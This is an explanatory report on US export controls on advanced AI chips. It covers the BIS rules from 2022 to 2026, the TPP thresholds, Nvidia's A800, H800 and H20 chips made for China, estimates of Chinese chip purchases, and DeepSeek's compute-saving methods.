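# Export controls on AI chips and competition among frontier AI developers

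## Chips, frontier developers and the purpose of export controls

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. States have long used export controls for weapons and for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States applied them to the specialised chips that companies use to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, with China as the main target. It has revised the rules repeatedly since then, and in November 2026 it extended them to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

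American officials have given more than one reason for the export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, described its 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), found broader aims: keeping the American lead in chips and AI, and slowing China's progress towards rival capabilities and a self-sufficient chip industry. A rule can serve one of these aims without serving the others. Keeping American chips out of Chinese military laboratories might have little effect on a Chinese chatbot company. If a rule also cuts off the chatbot company, Chinese chipmakers gain a customer that has to buy from them.

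### What compute does for a developer

Compute is the computing power a developer uses, and nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Some goes into training, in which software repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to fit enormous quantities of text and other data. Some goes into experiments, such as small trial runs and models that the company never releases. The rest goes into serving users, because each chatbot answer also requires computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and about half for serving users.

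The training run that produces a finished model uses a small share of a developer's research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. These estimates depend on assumed rental prices and on how heavily the chips were used, so the differences between the companies mean less than the common pattern. A developer short of chips can probably still complete its final run, but it has to cut back on the experiments that show what is worth training, or turn customers away.

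Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's median estimates of the chips in use at the end of 2025 are about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. All five are frontier developers, meaning their best models are at or near the highest capability reached anywhere. OpenAI's figure had grown about 17-fold in two years.

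Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. For models of the same period and developer, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of the score by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to about 69%. Training compute for the top models grew almost 5,000-fold over those years, while better methods shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues therefore attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and think it unlikely that any firm or country can stay dominant without superior access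 to it.

This is about the strongest evidence for the controls' central premise, but it has weaknesses. The frontier share comes from decomposing the scores of two models, Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, and GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for only 32% of the variation, less than factors specific to individual models did. A new flagship model also doesn't always need a larger training run than the last. GPT-5 used less compute in its final training than GPT-4.5 did, although OpenAI likely used more compute to develop it once experiments are included, as Epoch AI noted in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. The link between compute and capability is stronger for a developer's total compute supply over several years than for a comparison of any two models.

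### The firms behind the chip supply

Unlike training data and research ideas, chips cannot be emailed across a border. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments find compute easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models: large training runs need power-hungry buildings that outsiders can detect, sellers can withhold chips, and officials can count the operations a chip performs.

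Few firms supply these chips. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited in the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, Nvidia, a Californian company, accounted for 67% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Google for 18% and Amazon for 11%. All three design their own chips but outsource manufacturing, chiefly to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory packaged beside the processor, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

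Most of the alternatives for a buyer whom Nvidia turns away are therefore made in the same few factories. Those factories are in the United States or in places that rely on it for their security, and they use many American tools and much American design software. American firms account for 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, compared with 24% each for Europe and Japan. This gives Washington leverage over foreign companies, provided US law can reach them.

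### How an American export control works

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress directed the president to control exports for purposes that include preserving the country's "qualitative military superiority", but only to the extent necessary and after full consideration of the economic effects. Congress also cautioned in the Act that controls the United States applies alone to items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective. Controls on advanced AI chips have fit this policy because so few firms can make the chips, but they will fit it less well if Chinese chipmakers catch up.

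BIS carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. An export licence is government permission for a sale or transfer. Whether a shipment needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The Commerce Control List gives each kind of item a classification number. AI chips fall under 3A090 if they exceed certain performance thresholds, set mainly in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed. Computers and servers that contain these chips fall under 4A090. Since December 2024, 3A090.c has covered high-bandwidth memory.

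The regulations sort destination countries into groups. The most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. It has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, by the count in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. BIS treats Macau in the same way. The licence requirement also covers these countries' companies abroad, so a sale to a Malaysian firm with its ultimate parent in Beijing needs a licence just as a sale to Beijing does. BIS restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) and dated it back to November 2023.

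Sellers also need a licence to supply anyone on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. One weakness of this approach is that a business sold by a listed company may not itself be listed. In November 2020 the Chinese technology company Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a government-backed consortium. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed partnerships with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It then suspended the change for a year from 10 November 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025).

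Whether exporters can get a licence depends heavily on how officials review applications, which may be with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. In January 2026 BIS moved chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, without changing their classification. Baker McKenzie lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and proof of sufficient supply for American customers. Even a presumption of denial leaves officials some discretion, as BIS made clear in 2023. BIS can also act quickly by issuing "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public has finished commenting. It issued its main chip rules this way partly to keep buyers from stockpiling in the meantime, as the GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2024).

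American jurisdiction covers goods of American origin and anything leaving the United States. It also covers foreign goods with enough American content, normally 25%, or 10% for sanctioned destinations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. The longest reach comes from the foreign-direct product rules. Suppose a European company designs an AI chip, TSMC makes it in Taiwan and a customer in Shanghai orders it. The chip never touches American soil and may contain no American part. Under the version for advanced computing in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, it still needs to pass two tests:

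- Product: the chip falls under a number such as 3A090, and it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is.
- Destination: the seller knows that the chip is going to a country in certain groups, D:5 among them, or to a company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

If both conditions hold, American export rules apply to the sale. Since practically every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, nearly any chip fast enough to matter meets the product test.

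### From fewer chips to a longer lead

The case for the controls depends on four steps: licence requirements reduce the supply of advanced chips to Chinese developers, fewer chips leave them with less compute, less compute makes their models weaker or delays them, and this extends the United States' lead. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

Chips may still reach China because BIS licenses some sales and smugglers bring in other chips. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, a case Reuters described in *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Ansari points out that the controls give officials no way to verify where a chip goes after its sale. Chinese manufacturers can also supply some of the chips that the controls block, and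 the controls give them an incentive to do so.

A chip shortage in China need not leave its developers short of compute, because they can rent chips located elsewhere. Renting is common, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. For years BIS advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips in Singapore that it was barred from buying. The November 2026 rule changed that for large users, but *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) raises doubt about whether the 2018 Act authorizes BIS to issue all of it.

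The step from less compute to weaker models is the most contested. It looks sound at the frontier, for the reasons above, but much weaker behind it. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years. Followers also know which ideas worked and may train on the outputs of a more capable model (distillation), so they should need fewer of the experiments that use most research compute. Denain and Wu found signs of this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, so the evidence is inconclusive. National totals can also mislead. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five American developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a country with a small stock could still equip one strong developer by concentrating what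 it has.

Even a real delay helps the United States only if a lead of some months is worth having, and that depends more on the race between states than on chips. The controls also reduce sales for the American firms whose research sustains that lead. The American Action Forum notes that Cold War controls delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it, and expects the chip rules to do the same at best.

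It is hard to say how much the controls have delayed Chinese AI developers, because nobody can observe how they would have done with free access to American chips after 2022. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by eight months. The policy has achieved a good deal if they would have trailed by only two months without the controls, and nothing if they would have trailed by eight anyway, but the measured lag is the same in both cases. Comparing the years before and after the controls does not solve this problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip rules, and demand for AI chips rose sharply everywhere, so the earlier years are a poor guide to what Chinese companies would have bought.

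CSIS, a Washington research institute, argued in *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* that the controls led China to put more effort into subsidised chip development. But Beijing set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rules, so some of that effort would have come anyway. Another CSIS analysis, *Balancing the Ledger*, judged that the controls were having a significant impact on China's chip industry. Both can be right, since the controls could hurt the industry now while making its backers more determined to support it.

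Chips bought before an export rule keep working after it, so a developer that can't add to its stock is handicapped only as competitors add newer chips. OpenAI's compute is roughly quadrupling each year, so the effect of a shortage should grow with time. A strong Chinese model released soon after a new rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule has failed.

### The main rules by date

The dates come mostly from the Congressional Research Service, AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) and, for the latest rule, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

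- August 2018: Congress passes the Export Control Reform Act.
- May 2020: BIS extends its reach to foreign-made chips for Huawei.
- October 2022: BIS issues the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the thresholds and covers Chinese companies' operations abroad.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and puts 140 more entities on the Entity List.
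- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and new checks for chip factories and packagers.
- April 2025: Washington requires licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves H20 sales to China, with 15% of proceeds to go to the US government.
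- January 2026: BIS begins case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access through foreign data centres and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

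## The 2022 and 2023 chip rules and the chips Nvidia redesigned for China

BIS issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and rewrote the rule's central definition a year later. After each version, Nvidia sold Chinese customers chips that fell just outside the definition: the A800 and H800 from late 2022, and the H20 from early 2024. All three were legal when they went on sale, and Chinese companies bought roughly 1.7 million of them.

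### The two conditions in the 2022 rule

BIS was worried that China would use AI chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. It also argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell which purchases were harmless. Instead of judging each buyer, it drew a line around what a chip could do. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip bound for China needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

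- Link speed: the chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions. Traffic between the chip and its working memory does not count.
- Processing speed: the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, come to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying by the number of bits puts operations on numbers of different lengths on one scale. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

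BIS included link speed because no single chip can train a large model. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave the chips idle part of the time. The condition also spared graphics cards for video games, which can be fast at arithmetic but have little need for fast links.

The processing threshold is just below the 4,992 scored by the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any chip at least as capable as the A100. That may have been the intention, but the rule's definition didn't cover all such chips.

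### The A800 and H800

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by failing one. It reduced the link speed of the A100 and its successor, the H100, and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes them as basically identical to the originals apart from the slower links. The H800 also lost some speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. According to Epoch AI, the A800 was shipping by October 2022, the month the rule was issued, and the H800 by the end of that year.

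The H800 kept the full arithmetic speed of the H100, so for a year Nvidia could lawfully sell China a chip more than three times as fast as the A100, which it could not sell there. The H800's slower links between chips did slow large training runs. Engineers could reduce the slowdown by having chips exchange less data or exchange it while computing, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did. The links mattered much less for jobs that fit on a few chips.

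ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter's attempt to count the country's chips, calls the two models barely downgraded and blames poorly designed controls. BIS more or less agreed when it revised the rule in October 2023, explaining that it had learned of uncontrolled chips that were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones.

### Total processing performance and performance density

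The revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped link speed altogether. A fast enough chip now needed a licence however slowly it communicated with others. BIS also gave the measure of speed a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a fixed formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and neural network computation consists mostly of such steps. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score applies. Sellers have to use the peak rate that the manufacturer advertises, excluding any gain from skipping zeros in the data.

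The H100 can perform 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same.

If BIS had limited only TPP, a manufacturer could have divided a fast design into several small chips, each below the limit, and customers could have bought more of them. BIS prevented this by also limiting performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Dividing a chip into quarters reduces its TPP and its area by the same proportion, so its performance density stays the same.

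The 2023 thresholds combine the two measures. For data-centre chips going to China they work as follows:

| Category | TPP | Performance density | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Obtain a licence, with denial presumed |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Obtain a licence, with denial presumed |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for its decision |
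| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for its decision |

The A800 and H800 have the same TPP as the A100 and H100, so they now needed a licence too. In a regulatory filing, Nvidia (2023) listed all four among the products affected, along with the L40, the L40S and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. BIS had exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only those with a TPP below 4,800, and the RTX 4090 is above that. Sellers could still use the notification procedure for such cards.

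The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, a month after its announcement. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had been trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then. But in late October the US government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its fastest data-centre chips applied immediately.

### How the H20 fit under the thresholds

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 and the H200 (an H100 with more memory). This time Nvidia cut the arithmetic speed. The H20 can perform 148 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368, about 15% of the H100's or H200's.

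That is well below 4,800 and 32 points below 2,400, where the wider of the two notification categories begins. The H20 is above 1,600, however, so its performance density has to stay below 3.2. Hopper chips have a silicon area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives the H20 a density of 2.9. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without getting a licence or notifying BIS.

This result depends on the chip's large area. If Nvidia had put the same arithmetic speed on 400 square millimetres of silicon, the density would have been 5.92 and the chip would have needed a licence. Nvidia complied by selling a large, expensive chip that ran at a fraction of the speed it was capable of.

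### Training and serving

Neither version of the rule limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its own memory, and the H20 has higher bandwidth than the H100. *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk by Somala, a former congressional staff member, lists 4.0 terabytes per second for the H20 and 3.4 for the H100. The H20 also has more memory, at 96 gigabytes compared with 80.

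Memory bandwidth matters because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. Each token also depends on all the earlier ones, so the chip has to read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far.

A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each fits on either chip. To generate one token, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes, which takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 20.6 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, which even the H20 finishes in less than half a millisecond. Both chips therefore spend nearly all their time reading memory, and the H20 produces tokens about 18% faster, close to the 20% advantage in peak token output that Somala reports.

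The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can read the parameters once and use them for every user's next token, so each added user increases the arithmetic but not the time spent reading parameters. In the example above, the H100 overtakes the H20 at somewhat more than 40 simultaneous users. But each user needs a separate key-value cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. When conversations are long, memory therefore remains the bottleneck up to a larger number of users, and the H20's extra 16 gigabytes leave more room for the caches. The H20 is a good chip for serving users, though not always better than an H100.

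In training, by contrast, the text already exists, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens in parallel each time it reads the parameters. It also has to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Arithmetic speed is therefore usually the bottleneck. A developer would need almost seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, plus the space, electricity and networking to run them.

The 2023 thresholds therefore restricted training AI models much more than running them. This fits poorly with BIS's reasons for the rule, which covered deploying models as well as developing them. A military planner who uses an AI model needs chips to run it, even if somebody else trained it.

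Somala's main objection is that the line between training models and serving them to users has become less clear. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, use far more computation for each answer. Developers also train new models on text generated by their existing ones. Chips that are good at producing text therefore help developers improve their models as well as serve more users. They can also free a developer's faster chips for training. Somala does not show how much of a frontier model's development H20s could take over, but the argument is otherwise sound, and it became stronger as reasoning models spread.

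### How many chips China bought

Nvidia does not publish sales figures for each chip, so Epoch AI estimates them from the revenue Nvidia reports for AI computing hardware. It splits this revenue among the chips based on Nvidia's remarks to investors, then divides each chip's revenue by its estimated price.

Nvidia's revenue gives a rough estimate of how many H20s it sold. The H20 accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's $102.3 billion in computing revenue from February 2024 to January 2025, or $13.3 billion. At an average price of around $12,200, that makes 1.09 million chips. A further $4.6 billion of sales in spring 2025, at about $11,400 per chip, adds 0.4 million.

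ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data for its totals:

| Chip | Adapted from | Main reduction | TPP | On sale | Estimated sales to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Link speed | 4,992 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | H100 | Link speed | 15,832 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | H200 | Arithmetic speed | 2,368 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

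These numbers are less precise than they look. Reported prices for the H20 in 2024 ranged from $10,000 to $15,000, and that range alone would put the first year's sales anywhere between 0.9 and 1.3 million chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which documents the data, gives 90% confidence intervals that mostly extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The estimates for Nvidia are among the more reliable because the company discloses more than its competitors.

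The uncertainty does not affect the main comparison. Chinese companies bought almost 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s provided only about twice as much total arithmetic speed. At Epoch AI's average prices for 2024, H20s provided about a third as much arithmetic speed per dollar as H100s. The 2023 rule therefore made a large difference for training.

H100-equivalents understate how useful the H20 is for serving users because they measure only arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk itself says the unit is misleading for the H20. By memory bandwidth, 1.5 million H20s equal about 1.76 million H100s, nearly eight times the figure in the table.

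### The performance gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a dataset of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips to compare the highest TPP available each year with the highest TPP that Nvidia could export under the controls. The fastest chip in the data, the B300 of 2025, has 3.54 times the TPP of the H800, the best chip exportable under the 2022 rule. Under the thresholds that BIS introduced in 2023 and kept in 2025, the ratio is 23.6. It falls back to 3.54 if Chinese customers can buy the H200, which has the same TPP as the H800. Washington decided to allow these sales in December 2025.

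The 3.54 figure for the 2022 rule reflects the age of the H800, the last chip Nvidia designed for China before BIS changed the rule. The 2022 rule did not limit the arithmetic speed of chips with slow links, so under that rule Nvidia could have sold China a version of the B300 with slow links and the same TPP.

The 23.6 figure reflects a fixed ceiling, which becomes more restrictive every year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the gap between the best chips and a fixed threshold grows tenfold in under five years. Memory bandwidth, which the thresholds don't cover, has taken more than three years to double.

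Comparing single chips also overstates the gap between countries, because the rules do not limit how many permitted chips a customer may buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 offers only 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, far less than the difference in speed. A Chinese company could make up part of the shortfall by spending more, although it would still have to power and connect the extra chips.

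They doubt that such gaps last, citing Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, which failed to keep the technology from reaching the United States and continental Europe. McGuire is much more optimistic about the controls and argues that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is falling further behind Nvidia in both the quality and quantity of its chips. The thresholds cannot determine whether the gap lasts, because they apply only to chips within the reach of American law.

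### What a number can control

The main advantage of a numerical threshold is that sellers can apply it themselves. They can work out a chip's TPP from its published specifications and an area measurement, without knowing the customer's intentions. The 2022 version was less clear, and companies complained that processing speed could be calculated in several ways. A single formula also applies equally to all manufacturers, including those that have not yet designed an AI chip.

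But a manufacturer can also read the formula, and has an incentive to design a chip that scores slightly below the limit. This isn't legally evasion. BIS stated that it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade, so it meant to leave some chips permitted. The best permitted chip will therefore be strong in whatever the formula doesn't restrict. Under the 2022 rule, that was arithmetic speed on chips with slow links to other chips, and under the 2023 rule it was memory bandwidth.

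BIS tried to deal with this through the notification category. Lawyers writing on Mondaq called it a "gray zone", in which BIS could review chips near the threshold before they shipped and restrict them later if necessary. The H20 was just slow enough to avoid this category too. BIS could have lowered the thresholds further, but that would have caught more products that have little to do with frontier AI, as had already happened with the RTX 4090.

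A limit on memory bandwidth would have restricted the H20 more directly. The December 2024 restriction on high-bandwidth memory didn't affect the chip because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, it does not cover memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor. Until the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, Chinese internet companies could therefore still buy H20s with 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory attached, even though Chinese chipmakers couldn't buy current high-bandwidth memory for their own designs.

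## DeepSeek: a near-frontier developer under export controls

In December 2024 and January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones. It trained both on H800s, the chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule, and reported that training V3 cost less than $6 million. Some commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important.

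### The hedge fund and its chips

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which uses AI to make investment decisions. High-Flyer and other Chinese companies had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the 2022 rule because they expected further sanctions, according to BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* The fund held 10,000 A100s, a stock otherwise found only at China's technology giants, according to the interviewer in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 conversation with Liang. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* also traces DeepSeek's computing infrastructure and talent to the fund. DeepSeek therefore started with chips that it could no longer lawfully buy in 2023.

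DeepSeek was already known for low prices. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, cost about one-seventieth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese companies cut their prices in response.

### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text with 2,048 H800s, and the main stage took less than two months. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the computing time in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) and converts it to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) does the same for R1, which started from V3's parameters.

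| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1: trial version, R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final version | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total, on top of V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

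The V3 figure is credible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to the model's size and training data and arrives at about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

DeepSeek's reported training cost for V3 covers only the final run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and any chips the company owned but did not use for this run. If the final run took a share of research compute similar to those Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI and MiniMax, DeepSeek spent between $25 million and $58 million on research compute to produce V3.

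Estimates of the company's total chip stock are higher still. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cites a report by research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion, but adds that nobody outside can be certain of this. Liang told investors in 2026 that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA*. The two figures may be compatible, because an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. If three-fifths of the 50,000 chips were H20s, the total would be about 24,500 H100-equivalents.

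### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks called experts, and a routing step sends each token to the few that suit it best. The computation per token depends on the parameters in use, so V3 needed roughly an eighteenth as much as a conventional model of the same size. Overloaded experts delay the others, and the usual remedy, a training penalty for uneven loads, can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead lowered an expert's routing score slightly whenever it received too many tokens.

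A second method, multi-head latent attention, shrinks the key-value cache. The model stores one compressed vector for each earlier token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. According to the introduction to Liang's interview, this method uses 5–13% as much memory as the common design. The memory savings let each chip serve more users.

DeepSeek also saved time by doing most of V3's multiplications on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Because 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, a single extreme value can spoil the precision of all the values scaled with it. To preserve precision, DeepSeek gave small groups of values their own scales and regularly moved partial sums to more precise circuits. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

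Finally, the experts were on different servers, and exchanging data between them took about as long as the computation. A scheduling method, DualPipe, had each chip compute on one batch of data while sending and receiving another, which eliminated nearly all of the waiting. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

DualPipe was only partly a response to the H800's slow links. Nvidia had slowed the links between chips in the same server, but in DeepSeek's system these still carried 160 gigabytes per second, compared with 50 for the network between servers. A developer with H100s would have faced much the same bottleneck between servers. DeepSeek's memory savings are a better example of adapting to the H800, because they let DeepSeek avoid tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations across several chips and relies heavily on fast links between them.

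### R1 and the reaction of January 2025

DeepSeek published its method for R1, a reasoning model. OpenAI had released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without publishing how it worked.

The method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs instead of supplying examples to copy. For each question, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers, and a program checked each against the known solution. The training then compared every answer with the rest of its group:

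advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Because answers are compared with one another, this method doesn't need the second large model that older methods used to judge how well the first was doing.

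The trial version's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added example answers and further rounds of training to produce R1. The two reinforcement-learning runs took about 280 hours in total on 512 H800s.

Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's chatbot overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store within two weeks. Investors reasoned that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day, erasing $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment", and President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. In China, Liang appeared among officials and heads of state-owned companies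 at a government symposium, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

One reading of these events is that the controls backfired. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, argues that the controls forced Chinese businesses to find workarounds and new architectures, and that their progress now depends less on the amount of hardware. It grants that the controls bought time. The argument has a sound economic basis, since firms work harder to save an input when it becomes scarce. Liang gave it some support in 2024, when he said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get more capability from limited resources.

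The export controls probably strengthened DeepSeek's incentive to save compute, but its staff and its willingness to fund uncertain research seem to have mattered more. After almost two years of controls, Liang estimated in the same interview that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training, and another two to their use of data. DeepSeek's Chinese rivals faced the same controls, yet most of them copied the design of Meta's Llama models, which Liang considered two generations behind. American developers also have good reason to save compute, which is among their largest costs. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention began as one young researcher's idea, and a team spent months making it work.

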